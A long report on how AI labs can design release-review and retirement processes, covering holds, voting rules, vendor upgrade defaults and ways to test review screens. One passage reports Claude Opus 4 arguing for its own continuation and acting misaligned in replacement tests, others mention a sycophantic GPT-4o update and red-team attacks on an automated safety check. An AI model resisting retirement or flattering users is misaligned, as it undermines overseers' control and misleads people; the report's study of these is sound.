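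A release-review tool can follow the FDA's procedure by letting reviewers share evidence and questions freely but hiding every vote until all are in. It should then show how each reviewer voted, so that someone is accountable for the decision. The last person to vote can delay everyone, so the lab needs a deadline and a deputy who can vote in a late reviewer's place. Hiding the votes also keeps reviewers from seeing a specialist's judgment, which is a loss unless the specialist explains the relevant evidence beforehand.

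### Approval by the candidate's sponsor

The person who most wants a launch can sometimes approve it. On GitHub, a listed reviewer who starts a deployment can also approve it, unless the team has turned on the setting that prevents self-review. One approval is enough, so that person can release a model without anyone else looking at it.

A sponsor's vote also weakens stricter rules. If one of six independent reviewers is a sponsor who always approves, the share of unfit candidates released rises from 1.1% to 3.1% when the lab requires five approvals, and from 0.07% to 0.24% when it requires six.

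GitHub's setting prevents only the person who started a deployment from approving it, so a sponsor can ask a colleague to start it and then approve it themselves. A lab should record who is sponsoring each candidate and bar that person from voting, regardless of who starts the deployment. The rule should also cover members of the launch team, since people who already believe in a product tend to read later results too favourably. Sponsors should still present evidence and answer questions because they often know the model best. A small company may have nobody else with the right knowledge and might need to pay an outside reviewer.

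The rule is hardest to apply to chief executives. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive helps make the final decision and is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Barring the chief executive from deciding would take responsibility away from the person best able to enforce a refusal. A company could instead require a second approval from someone whose pay and position don't depend on the launch, such as a board member. That person would receive the reviewers' original votes and reasons as well as the summary.

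## Holding a release and retiring a model in use

A reviewer may be unwilling to approve a candidate model but have no good reason to reject it. For example, a test may need repeating, or a specialist may have a concern that nobody has investigated. A hold keeps the model out of use while someone gathers the missing evidence. Reviewers face a similar choice after release, when signs of a fault build up slowly and reviewers must decide whether they are enough to retire the model.

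### Doubtful cases on a two-button screen

If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who doesn't know yet still has to pick one. The choice may then depend on things unrelated to the candidate model's merits. Most doubtful cases will probably end as approvals if rejecting a model creates hours of extra work, or as rejections if a bad release could end the reviewer's career. Either way, the record shows a firm decision, so nobody looks for the missing evidence.

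A short calculation shows how much a hold can be worth. Let p be the chance that the candidate is unfit, H the harm of releasing an unfit model, D the harm of declining a fit one, and w the harm of waiting for a test that settles the matter. The expected harm of each choice is:

approve: p × H

reject: (1 − p) × D

hold: w

With H = 9 and D = 1, approving and rejecting have the same expected harm, 0.9, when p is 10%. If waiting causes a harm of 0.2, a hold is the best choice when p is between about 2% and 80%. If waiting causes a harm of 0.8, that range shrinks to between about 9% and 20%, and if waiting causes a harm above 0.9, a hold is never the best choice. Short holds are therefore worth much more than long ones. It is also worth waiting less time for a test that might give the wrong result.

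People are more inclined to wait when they have two good options than when they have one. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale on a popular CD player. When that was the only offer, 34% preferred to wait and learn more. When the shop also had a better player at a good price, 46% preferred to wait. When the second player was clearly inferior instead, only 24% preferred to wait.

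When scores are good but testers are uneasy, as in the review of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, the reviewer faces a conflict of this kind. If the tool has no hold button, a reviewer who wants to wait may leave the candidate pending. However, the students in the experiment had no more reason to distrust the first player after the second one appeared. Reviewers will likewise use a hold button in some cases where they find the choice unpleasant and no further test would help.

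### What doctors did with a "later" button

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at 15 American primary care clinics responded to a warning about patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. When a doctor opened such a patient's record, the warning appeared and recommended a drug, with the order already ticked. The doctor had to accept the recommendation, override it with a reason from a list, or choose "remind me next visit", which required no reason.

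The warning appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases and postponed it in 14.6%. But many of the overrides were also postponements, because the most common reasons doctors gave were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the record or talk to the patient. Adding these 650 overrides to the 182 postponements means that doctors put off a decision in about two thirds of cases. A manager who looked only at the override rate would mistake most of these delays for disagreement.

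Of the 182 postponements, 18 were followed by another at a later visit, and some doctors kept postponing for several visits. Samal and colleagues suggest that busy doctors may have valued the advice but had no time to act on it, or that they may have used the button to avoid giving a reason. The study didn't compare versions of the button with and without a required reason, so it can't separate these explanations.

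Part of the problem was that the warning often appeared before the doctor had seen the patient. One doctor commented, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Similarly, reviewers will enter needless holds if a review tool prompts them for a decision while tests are still running. The tool can avoid this by prompting them only when the planned evidence is complete, but they may then learn later about problems that appeared early.

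The warning was still useful even though doctors could postpone it. Doctors who could see it ordered treatment in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors in the trial's other group, who could not see it. A postponed warning also reappeared automatically at the patient's next visit. A release-review tool will bring back an AI model on hold only if someone designs it to.

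### The parts of a working hold

A hold needs to include enough information for a colleague to finish the work if the reviewer leaves. The example in the table is a candidate model that revealed personal details in some test conversations.

| Part | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | It revealed personal details in 3 of 200 long conversations | Later reviewers can't tell whether the team has fixed the problem |
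| Owner | A named engineer on the privacy team | Everyone assumes that somebody else is working on it |
| Evidence awaited | 2,000 new conversations, of which no more than 2 may reveal personal details | The launch team can call any result good enough |
| Next review | 19 March | The hold lasts until people forget about it |
| Expiry | If nobody has reviewed the case by 26 March, the model stays blocked and the case goes to the head of safety | Silence releases the model, or the case disappears |

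The owner can come from the launch team, which usually knows best how to fix the fault, but someone outside the team should decide whether the new evidence meets the condition. The tool should also label the date "next review" rather than "new launch date". Otherwise, people could start planning around a launch on that date, and the reviewer would face the same pressure again a few weeks later.

When a hold expires, the release should stay blocked until a more senior person rejects the candidate, approves it on the evidence, or renews the hold and explains why. This gives senior staff more cases, some of them trivial. Letting the original reviewer renew the hold once before it goes to senior staff would reduce the number of cases and still give a slow test time to finish.

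Filling in five fields is more work than pressing "approve", so the form could discourage the holds it is meant to support. One solution is to let a reviewer place a hold immediately with a one-line reason and complete the other fields within a day. Some reviewers will then use holds to put off difficult decisions, as some of the doctors may have done, but sending incomplete holds to their manager the next day would limit how long they can do so.

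### How software handles an inconclusive test

Automated tests can also be inconclusive, and teams need a rule for handling those results. Argo Rollouts lets a team set separate limits for passing and failing. In one of its examples, a success rate of at least 0.90 passes and a rate below 0.50 fails. A rate of 0.70 is inconclusive, so the rollout pauses at its current step until a person resumes or aborts it. The tool's documentation recommends this setup for teams that want software to collect the measurements and a person to judge them.

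In canary mode, which sends a share of traffic to the new version, pausing the rollout doesn't withdraw that version. If 20% of users are already receiving it, they continue to receive it while the team decides what to do. When the team suspects a problem with a language model, pausing keeps the problem from reaching more users but leaves those 20% exposed. A stricter tool would first return them to the old version.

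Other settings can approve a release before its test has finished. In Argo Rollouts' blue-green mode, where all users switch at once, a team can make the new version wait for a test to succeed. But if the team has also set a time for automatic promotion, the tool marks the unfinished test as successful when that time is up and makes the switch.

The effect of missing data depends on how an engineer writes the test's conditions. If a measurement returns no valid number, the test fails when the team has set only a success condition, and is inconclusive when the team has set both success and failure conditions. An engineer can also write a condition that counts the missing number as a success. A review tool for AI models should treat a missing result as inconclusive unless somebody has decided otherwise for that test, because a reviewer who sees "passed" has no reason to check whether the test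 produced any data.

Records of inconclusive tests may not last either. By default, Argo Rollouts stores the last five unsuccessful test runs, including inconclusive ones. That is enough for an engineer fixing yesterday's update, but someone deciding a year later whether to retire a model would need the old results. Keeping test scores longer is cheap, but keeping thousands of complete conversations costs more.

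CircleCI, whose software builds and releases other software, has added several parts of a proper hold. According to CircleCI's *Inconclusive Deployments*, inconclusive releases used to stall silently. The software now gives them their own label and emails the person who started the release, with the reason and links to promote or cancel it. If nobody responds within a time that each organisation can set, the software cancels the release. Cancelling is the safer default, but the person who started a release probably wants it to go ahead, so a lab should send the same message to an independent reviewer.

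### Holds that end as slow approvals or silent rejections

A hold improves decisions only if the lab learns something from it. The signal detection model from the start of this report can show how much this matters. Fit candidates score around 0 and unfit ones around 1.5, with higher scores indicating more sign of trouble. A single threshold of 0.75 separates approvals from rejections. Suppose the lab instead approves candidates below 0.25, rejects those above 1.25 and holds the rest. About 30% of fit candidates and 30% of unfit ones then go on hold.

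| What happens to doubtful candidates | Unfit candidates released | Fit candidates released |
|---|---|---|
| No hold, one threshold at 0.75 | 23% | 77% |
| Held, then all released without new evidence | 40% | 89% |
| Held, and never released | 11% | 60% |
| Held, then judged by a new test that is right 90% of the time | 14% | 86% |

The hold reduces both kinds of error if the lab has a good test; otherwise it only moves the threshold. If every hold ends in release, the lab releases more unfit models than it did with two buttons, even though its process looks more careful. If holds never end, 40% of the fit candidates stay out of use, although reviewers rejected only 11% of them.

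A lab can watch for both problems by recording how each hold ended and what new evidence arrived during it. If several held models in a row are released with no new evidence recorded, the holds are slow approvals. Candidates whose holds have been renewed two or three times are probably rejections that nobody wanted to write down. If half of all held candidates stay on hold at each monthly review, one in eight will still be waiting after three months, by which time the team may have moved on to a newer model. It is more honest to reject such a candidate and record why, so that the next version doesn't have the same fault.

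### Releasing to some users first

A staged release is a partial hold, in which some people get the model while the rest wait. It limits the harm from common faults that staff can see and reverse, but it is much less effective against rare ones. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000 and the first stage covers 10,000 conversations, the chance that it appears even once is about 10%. A staged release can also miss a fault that users like, as happened when OpenAI gave its flattering update to a small group first.

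OpenAI used a longer version of this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. In February it published a small version and withheld the full one because it feared misuse, such as the mass production of fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The delay gave the company time between stages to check for misuse and gather the evidence that this kind of hold requires. But other researchers published a similar model in August, so by the end there was less to gain from waiting.

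Anthropic's current pause on the general release of new advanced models is a broader hold. It is reportedly meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, but outsiders can't tell from that which result would end the pause. A company may have good reason to keep such a condition private, for example if disclosing it would reveal a weakness to attackers, but its own reviewers still need it in writing.

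For a single candidate, the tool should treat each stage as a separate decision with its own evidence and date. If the next stage starts automatically when the time is up, the release is slowed rather than held, because nobody has to decide whether to continue. Separate decisions take more of the reviewers' time, so a lab might use them for new models and let minor updates advance on test results alone.

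### When a replacement arrives without a review

After release, keeping the model in use is the status quo, and removing it takes a decision that perhaps nobody feels responsible for. If a company rents its models from a supplier, however, the supplier will eventually retire the model, and the company's settings determine what happens then.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, offers three upgrade policies for its standard deployments of OpenAI models. According to Microsoft's *Working with models*, a deployment can move to a new version within two weeks of that version becoming the default, move only when its current version retires, or never move automatically. A deployment set never to move automatically stops working on the retirement date if the customer hasn't upgraded it. If the customer doesn't choose a policy, Azure upgrades the deployment when its current version retires.

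A hospital could therefore spend months testing a model for summarising patients' records and later find that a different version, which no one there has reviewed, is writing the summaries. The supplier has presumably tested the new version, but not on that hospital's records. Even an improved model may format its answers differently or leave out a detail that the staff rely on.

The setting is also easy to overlook. Until somebody changes it, Azure's programming interface omits it from its response, and the command-line tool shows it as "null". Engineers who use the command-line tool have to switch to PowerShell or the programming interface to change it. The default is the same in every tool, but a person's chance of noticing it depends on which one they use. A simple improvement would be to display a message such as "will upgrade automatically on 1 June" in all of them.

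Microsoft announces a new default model version on Azure at least two weeks ahead, lets customers test it in a separate deployment, and keeps the earlier version until its retirement date so that they can switch back. It emails retirement notices to subscription owners and contributors, who may not be the people who reviewed the model. Upgrades also go ahead in regions where the new version was not yet available, so customers there have less opportunity to test it locally.

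Other suppliers have chosen different defaults. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. GitHub withdrew six models from most parts of Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September and told administrators of business accounts that they might need to enable the replacements (GitHub, 2026). OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that organisations' ChatGPT workspaces use the newest models automatically, but that organisations can turn on some older ones for a limited time.

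| Service and setting | What happens when the model retires | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, upgrade with each new default | The deployment has usually moved already | Nothing |
| Azure, upgrade at retirement, or nothing set | A new version takes over | Nothing |
| Azure, no automatic upgrade | Requests return errors | Choose a new version |
| Claude API | Requests return errors | Change the model named in the code |
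| GitHub Copilot | The model disappears from most features | Choose another, which an administrator may have to enable |
| ChatGPT for organisations | The workspace uses newer models | Nothing, or turn on an older model for a while |

Whether an error or an unreviewed replacement is worse depends on the use. A tool that drafts meeting notes can probably accept a new version without a review. For a system that advises on drug doses, a visible failure is safer than a silent change if staff have another way to do the work. A customer can avoid both by testing the replacement early and switching by hand before the retirement date, but someone has to be responsible for this months in advance.

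### What a withdrawal needs in advance

A "retire" button is of little use if pressing it leaves people without a service, so the lab needs a working earlier version. Software often removes that version quickly. After an update, Argo Rollouts waits 30 seconds by default before it starts to shut down the old copies. That is enough time to redirect traffic, but far too little to discover that a language model has begun to flatter people, which took OpenAI days. Argo Rollouts can fast-track a return to a recent version, but only if the team has turned that feature on.

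Keeping the old model running costs money because it occupies computers that could serve the new one. It is cheaper to keep a few copies running and reserve the right to take over more machines in an emergency. Storing only the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is cheaper still, but staff must load them onto servers before anyone can use the model.

Staff should also practise returning to the old model, because the software around it changes after a launch and may no longer work with it. For example, Anthropic removed several request settings in an October 2026 version of its programming interface, so code written for an earlier version of the interface can fail until someone edits it. A drill every few months would reveal such problems at a quiet time, though it takes engineers away from other work and carries a small risk of disrupting the live service.

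Someone must have the authority to withdraw the model at any hour. OpenAI made the first correction to its sycophantic update on a Sunday night. If a withdrawal needs the same signatures as a launch, a fault discovered at the weekend can affect users until Monday. A named person on duty should be able to restore an earlier approved version without anyone else's approval and explain the decision to the reviewers the next day. That person will sometimes withdraw a model that was fit to stay in use, and colleagues should accept such mistakes as a result of acting quickly.

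The withdrawal also has to reach every place where the model runs. In medicine, when prescribers discontinue a drug in their own records, the news does not always reach the pharmacy. *CancelRx implementation* cites a 2012 study in which pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of discontinued medicines, and about a third of those dispensed carried a high risk of harm. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* describes an American health system that changed its software to send the cancellation to the pharmacy unless the prescriber opts out. A retire button could likewise notify every internal product and partner by default.

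A record can also show something as active after people have decided to stop it. In *Use of an Electronic Medication Administration Record (eMAR) for Surveillance*, a study of antibiotics and similar drugs in hospital, the most common explanation for a missed dose was technical, usually that doctors had meant to stop the drug but had not discontinued the order in the computer. A model registry can similarly list a model as approved long after staff have stopped using it, and somebody may later deploy it in good faith.

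Planned retirements also need notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models, and the retirement dates it announced in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. But partner companies can set their own dates. Copilot dropped Claude Opus 4.6 in September 2026, while Anthropic will keep it on its own platform until at least February 2027. Such differences confuse customers. The day after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, whether the Azure versions would also be retired. Patel wanted to switch before a live product failed.

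### GPT-4o and the difficulty of letting go

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes how some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's people-pleasing style. OpenAI brought the model back only for paying subscribers.

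OpenAI (2026) said it brought back GPT-4o because some users preferred its warmth and some needed more time to move work such as creative writing to another model. Longer notice could have given users that time. The preference for warmth is harder to address because that warmth was closely related to the flattery that had made an earlier update unfit. These users' protests showed that they wanted the model, but not that it was good for them.

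OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. It said that by then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, and that it had made newer models warmer and easier to customise. That is still a thousand people in every million, and those who remain to the end are likely to be the most attached. Waiting made the retirement easier for most people, but it also kept in use the model that scored worst for sycophancy in OpenAI's lineup.

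GPT-4o also stayed available to developers through OpenAI's programming interface after it was "retired", so other companies' products could continue to use it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that organisations kept some GPT-5 models for six days longer than other customers. Staggered dates like these are reasonable when a model is retired because of cost, but if it is retired because of harm, the record should list every way people can still use it.

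A review tool should therefore record why a model is being retired. If the company is only saving money, it can bring the model back when customers object. If reviewers found the model unfit, bringing it back is a new release and needs a new review, regardless of complaints. Without a recorded reason, staff under pressure from customers can't easily tell which case applies.

### Keeping retired models

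Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the company retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in line with their number. It also lists the drawbacks: users lose models they value, researchers lose the chance to study them, and the models themselves might have interests that matter morally, though Anthropic calls this last concern the most speculative.

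Anthropic also describes a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It mostly used ethical means, but it engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no other option. These tests don't show that a model would resist a real retirement, but they are a good reason to keep a model that is up for retirement away from the review tool, even if staff normally use it as an assistant there.

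The company has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as it exists, and to interview each model before retirement and preserve the answers. Keeping the weights makes retirement less final, which should make retirement easier to choose when the evidence is uncertain. But it does little for a customer whose product stops working when the model is retired, and the company has to protect the stored weights from theft, including those of models it withdrew as dangerous.

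Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its app can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. The company has not promised this for other models. The Decoder reports criticism that Anthropic's treatment of Opus 3, which includes publishing essays by the model, makes it hard to tell philosophical caution from marketing. The intermediate status is useful for release review. A lab can take a model out of general use but keep it available to people with a particular need, unless it retired the model because of a danger that those people could also cause or suffer.

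### Approvals that expire

If people tend to put off retiring a model because it takes effort, a lab could reverse the default and let every approval expire unless somebody renews it. Hospitals have tried this with urinary catheters, which staff often leave in after the patient has stopped needing them. The risk of infection rises the longer a catheter stays in.

Loeb, Hunt and O'Halloran (2008), in *Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients*, reported a randomised trial with 692 patients. In one group, nurses had a standing order to remove the catheter if the patient no longer met set criteria. On average, these patients had a catheter for 1.34 fewer days than patients who received usual care, and had 1.69 fewer days of catheter use without a good medical reason. The rate of urinary infections was about the same in both groups, so the order changed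 what staff did without a clear benefit to health.

A review of 14 studies found larger effects. HCPLive's *Reminder Systems Can Reduce Catheter Associated UTIs* reports that reminders and stop orders together were associated with 52% fewer infections and 37% less time with a catheter. Not all of the studies assigned patients at random, and the combined figures don't show the effect of stop orders alone.

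Neither result tests expiry directly, because the nurses in the trial checked each patient against criteria. A closer test is Columbia University's *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, a trial with 79,369 patients. It compared catheter orders that expire after 48 hours with orders that have no end date. The trial is complete, but its results don't appear to have been published.

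Stopping early also has risks. *Acute urinary retention and urinary tract infection after short‐course urinary drainage* cites a meta-analysis in which patients whose catheter was removed within 24 hours had about half as many symptomatic infections but were 1.81 times as likely to need another catheter. Similarly, if an approval expired too soon, some fit models would be taken out of service and returned a week later, disrupting their users twice.

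One hospital's catheter rules are a compromise. Under the University of Toledo's *Indwelling Foley Catheter Care*, a patient who has a catheter but no order for it goes on a daily list, rather than having the catheter removed automatically. A nurse then checks whether the patient still needs it. After removing a catheter, staff watch for signs that the patient can't manage without it.

The same approach suits most AI models. Suppose a lab has 20 models in use, of which 2 have become unfit, and the owners answer 90% of renewal requests. When they answer, they renew every fit model and recognise half of the unfit ones, so they retire 0.9 unfit models on average. If the tool also shut down every model whose owner did not answer, it would remove another 0.2 unfit models and 1.8 fit ones on average. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if leaving an unfit model in use until someone checks it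 does more than nine times the harm of interrupting a fit one. That might be true of a model that could help someone build a weapon, but an urgent check is better for most others.

Expiry works only for models with a recorded approval. Hospitals ran into this problem with catheters, which staff often placed without a doctor's order, as Today's Hospitalist's *Putting catheters on a clock* explains. A lab's equivalent is an experimental model that a team has quietly begun to use for real work. The lab therefore needs a list of every model that is running before it sets expiry dates.

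Reviewers can also start approving renewals out of habit, as they can with any frequent request. Renewing ordinary models yearly and the most capable ones quarterly would keep the number of requests manageable. The form should show what has changed since the last approval, such as new complaints, tests and uses. Any serious incident should bring the review forward.

The lab also has to decide what replaces a model whose approval has expired. If the tool switches users to the newest version, as Azure does at retirement, it in effect releases another model that nobody on the users' side has reviewed. The replacement should be a version that already has a valid approval for the same use. If there isn't one, the tool should warn the owner early enough to review a replacement before the approval expires.

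## Testing whether a review tool biases decisions

A lab that has changed its defaults, warnings or voting rules needs to know whether its decisions have improved. The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but a rate of 95% can be healthy or worrying, depending on how many weak candidates teams withdraw before review and how carefully reviewers read. Suppose two labs each start 100 candidates. At the first, teams withdraw 40 after poor early tests, and reviewers approve 57 of the remaining 60, which is 95%. At the second, teams submit all 100, and reviewers approve 95 for release without reading much.

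### Records that separate careful review from routine clicking

Most of the evidence that distinguishes these two labs can come from the review tool's own records.

| Record | Sign of careful review | Sign of routine clicking | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals before review | Teams withdraw candidates after poor tests | Almost every candidate reaches review | Teams may withdraw candidates because of cost |
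| Reading time | Longer for complicated candidates | Much the same for all of them | People leave pages open or read a copy elsewhere |
| Reasons given | They discuss particular results | The same few words each time | An AI assistant can write a convincing reason |
| Reversals after release | Few, although staff look for faults | Many | There are also few if nobody looks |
| Holds | Most end with new evidence | None, or most end without new evidence | A lab with strict early tests may need few |

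Reading time is useful only when compared with how much there was to read. Suppose a reviewer spends 12 minutes on a small update with 10 new test results and 13 minutes on a new model with 400. An average of 12.5 minutes would hide the fact that the second review allowed about two seconds per result, so the reviewer either relied on a summary or didn't read the results.

A lab should look at these records together, because each has an innocent explanation. Even if they all point to careless reviewing, the cause may be something other than the tool, such as too many cases or a manager telling reviewers to hurry. To measure the tool's effect, the lab has to change the tool and keep everything else the same.

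### Replaying past reviews

In a replay, reviewers judge past release candidates on different versions of the review screen. Staff choose the candidates, including some that the lab later withdrew, and restore the evidence that reviewers had on the day of the decision. They remove the outcome and disguise details that would identify the model. Each reviewer sees half of the candidates on the current screen and half on an altered one, such as one with "hold" preselected instead of "approve". Staff assign candidates to screens at random, and nobody judges the same candidate twice.

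Because both screens show the same evidence, a consistent difference in decisions must come from the screen. The lab can also estimate how many errors each screen causes, but only among candidates it released. The known faults in a replay are therefore mostly ones that reviewers missed the first time, and these may be harder to notice than the average fault.

Reviewers can also answer a few questions about the evidence and say how confident they are in each decision. A Brier score measures how well their confidence matches their results by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so a reviewer who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if the decision was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval screens for AI agents, people who saw a short description had a Brier score of 0.210 and answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly, while people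 who saw all the evidence organised by its effect had a score of 0.143 and answered 81.7% correctly. These measures help a lab tell whether a new screen improves understanding or only makes people stricter. The organised screen also took more effort, with a workload rating of 43.0 out of 100 compared with 27.3 for the short description.

A replay can't test what happens when nobody responds, because its participants have agreed to respond. It also has no launch team waiting for the answer. Some old cases are too well known to disguise. For example, most AI specialists would recognise the flattering GPT-4o update from a description of its behaviour.

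### Planting candidates with known faults

A lab can also plant a deliberately faulty candidate in the normal review queue. Staff can alter a real candidate's test results to check whether reviewers notice a problem in the report. Training a model to have the fault costs more but also checks whether the lab's own tests detect it. The software must block deployment of a planted candidate even if the reviewer approves it, and staff should tell the reviewer it was planted right after the decision.

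The lab should also plant sound candidates with odd but harmless results. Otherwise a reviewer who declines everything would get a perfect score, which is why Hossain and colleagues reported approvals of safe requests next to approvals of unsafe ones.

Airports routinely use planted cases. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, a message appears on the screen. Supervisors can also follow each screener's results over time. Hofer and Schwaninger, who studied these records in 2005, recommended combining many results before judging a screener and using a large and representative set of threats. They also advised accounting for each image's difficulty, since a gun is easier to recognise from the side than end-on.

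A release-review team would struggle to follow the advice to combine many results. If a lab plants ten faulty candidates in a year and reviewers stop seven, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. Ten results are enough to show that reviewers miss a certain kind of fault, but too few to rank reviewers or compare two screens. X-ray screeners also learn the result of a test within seconds, whereas a planted candidate may take several days of a specialist's time.

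Planted cases test only faults that somebody thought of, and a lab that reuses them may train its staff to recognise the test. Apollo Research avoided this problem when it tested auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic strengthened the check using some successful attacks that Apollo had shared, and Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A lab could likewise keep some planted faults secret from the people who design its review tool.

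### Randomising the screen for low-risk releases

The most realistic test compares two versions of the review screen in real reviews. The lab chooses releases that it can easily reverse, such as small changes to an internal assistant, and randomly assigns each one to a screen. Before starting, staff write down how long the trial will last and what they will measure, such as approvals, holds, and reversals within 90 days. This stops them from picking whichever result looks best.

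Real launches depend on these decisions, and reviewers can fail to respond, so this method can test the effect of a timeout as well as a layout. It can't show how reviewers would treat a frontier model, which they would study for longer and discuss with more colleagues. Faults may also be so rare among small updates that the lab learns almost nothing about how often reviewers miss them, even if it learns a lot about approvals.

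If the lab randomly assigns screens by release, the same reviewer uses both and may carry habits from one to the other. Assigning them by reviewer prevents this, but a team of 12 then gives only 12 people to compare. The lab can also switch the whole team between screens every few weeks in random order, much as Montoy and colleagues varied the default number of opioid tablets in two emergency departments.

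The trial has to be long enough for reviewers to get used to the screen. In Benk and Miller's experiment with word puzzles, people who saw an AI's recommendation, alone or with an explanation, needed less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. People who saw no recommendation showed no such change. A trial that ended after the first few reviews could therefore underestimate the effect of a recommended verdict.

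### Asking a second group to judge without the score

To test a summary score, the lab can give the same evidence to two groups but show the score to only one. The groups work separately, and the lab compares their decisions on each candidate before they talk to each other. In a hypothetical test with 50 candidates, the results might be:

| | Approved without the score | Declined without the score |
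|---|---|---|
| Approved with the score | 38 | 8 |
| Declined with the score | 1 | 3 |

The group with the score approved 46 candidates and the other group approved 39. The evidence about the score's effect comes from the nine candidates on which the groups disagreed. The group with the score approved eight of these, and the other group approved one. If the score had no effect and each disagreement was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Staff can read the eight cases to find out what the score led people to overlook.

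The same result could occur if one group had stricter members, so a random draw should decide who sees the score for each candidate. Even then, the test doesn't show whose decisions were better. The score may have helped people approve eight fit candidates that the others declined out of excessive caution. Adding planted cases to the 50 would help show which group was right. The test also doubles the number of reviewers needed, and a score that is already common knowledge inside the lab is hard to hide.

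A real second judgement can be valuable even when it isn't blind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, received the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A single "low risk" rating would have hidden this disagreement. But METR had read Anthropic's conclusions first, so the review can't show how much they influenced METR's own.

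### How many reviews a test needs

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new screen lowers approvals from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, the usual formula is:

reviews per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

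Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 reviews for each version, where 7.85 depends on the chosen significance level and power. A lab with ten major releases a year would need 40 years to complete the trial. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, requires about 680 reviews per version.

If the lab cares most about unfit models, it also needs to measure false approvals rather than all approvals. Detecting a rise in the false-approval rate from 23% to 40% takes about 110 unfit candidates per version, or about 1,100 candidates in total per version if one in ten is unfit. In a replay or a planted test, the lab can choose the proportion of unfit candidates, so it doesn't have to wait for enough of them to arrive.

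A replay can collect judgements quickly by using several reviewers. If 20 people each judge 20 old candidates, half on each screen, each screen receives 200 judgements, about ten per candidate. But ten opinions on one candidate are not ten independent pieces of evidence. An obvious fault will lead almost everyone to decline, and a hidden one will lead almost everyone to approve. A common correction is:

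effective number = total judgements ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here, m is the number of judgements per candidate, and r measures how similar those judgements are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 candidates, m = 10 and r = 0.3, the 200 judgements give about as much information as 54 independent ones. Each additional reviewer adds less, and for the same candidates and r, the effective number can never exceed 67.

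That correction applies in full if each screen shows different candidates. A replay needs a smaller correction because both screens show the same ones, so a difficult candidate lowers approvals on both and much of its effect on the comparison cancels out. Differences in reviewers' strictness also matter less when everyone uses both screens. However, the replay still tests only 20 candidates. If the new screen helps only with privacy faults and the set contains one of them, a hundred more reviewers won't show whether it helps with other privacy faults. At two hours each, 400 judgements also take 800 hours of specialists' work.

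Hossain and colleagues had the same problem with 960 decisions by 80 people. Treating every decision as independent would have made the results look too precise, so they used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between scenarios. Participants approved 32.5% of unsafe requests on one of the two most detailed screens and 24.2% on the other. Even if the decisions were independent, confirming a difference of that size would take about 460 unsafe requests per screen, and the study had 120 per screen.

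Most labs can therefore expect a test to reveal large effects and specific weaknesses, but an inconclusive result would not prove that the tool is harmless. Labs could pool results by running the same replay, but they would have to share evidence about their models or agree on a set of invented models.

### How testing can go wrong

Replays may underestimate the effect of a launch date or an impatient manager, because a reviewer in a replay won't upset a colleague by declining a candidate or harm anyone by approving it. Planted cases avoid much of this problem if reviewers can't tell them from real ones, but convincing cases are difficult to build when reviewers know the development team. A lab can check its replays against the randomised trial of low-risk releases. If the same change to the screen has a similar effect in both, the replay results are more believable.

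Reviewers may also change their behaviour because they know about the tests. The lab benefits if they read more carefully all year, although its measurements then describe reviewers who know they are being tested. But it is worse off if they learn what planted faults look like and search only for those. Staff should announce that tests take place without saying when, and vary the faults. They should also avoid punishing people for a single miss, because a reviewer who is afraid of failing a test can protect themselves by declining every doubtful candidate.

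Secret tests can also damage trust. A specialist who spends three days on a fake candidate may resent it, and a launch team whose real candidate was delayed has reason to complain. Planting shorter cases, such as one altered test report instead of a whole model, takes less of the reviewers' time but tests a smaller part of the review.

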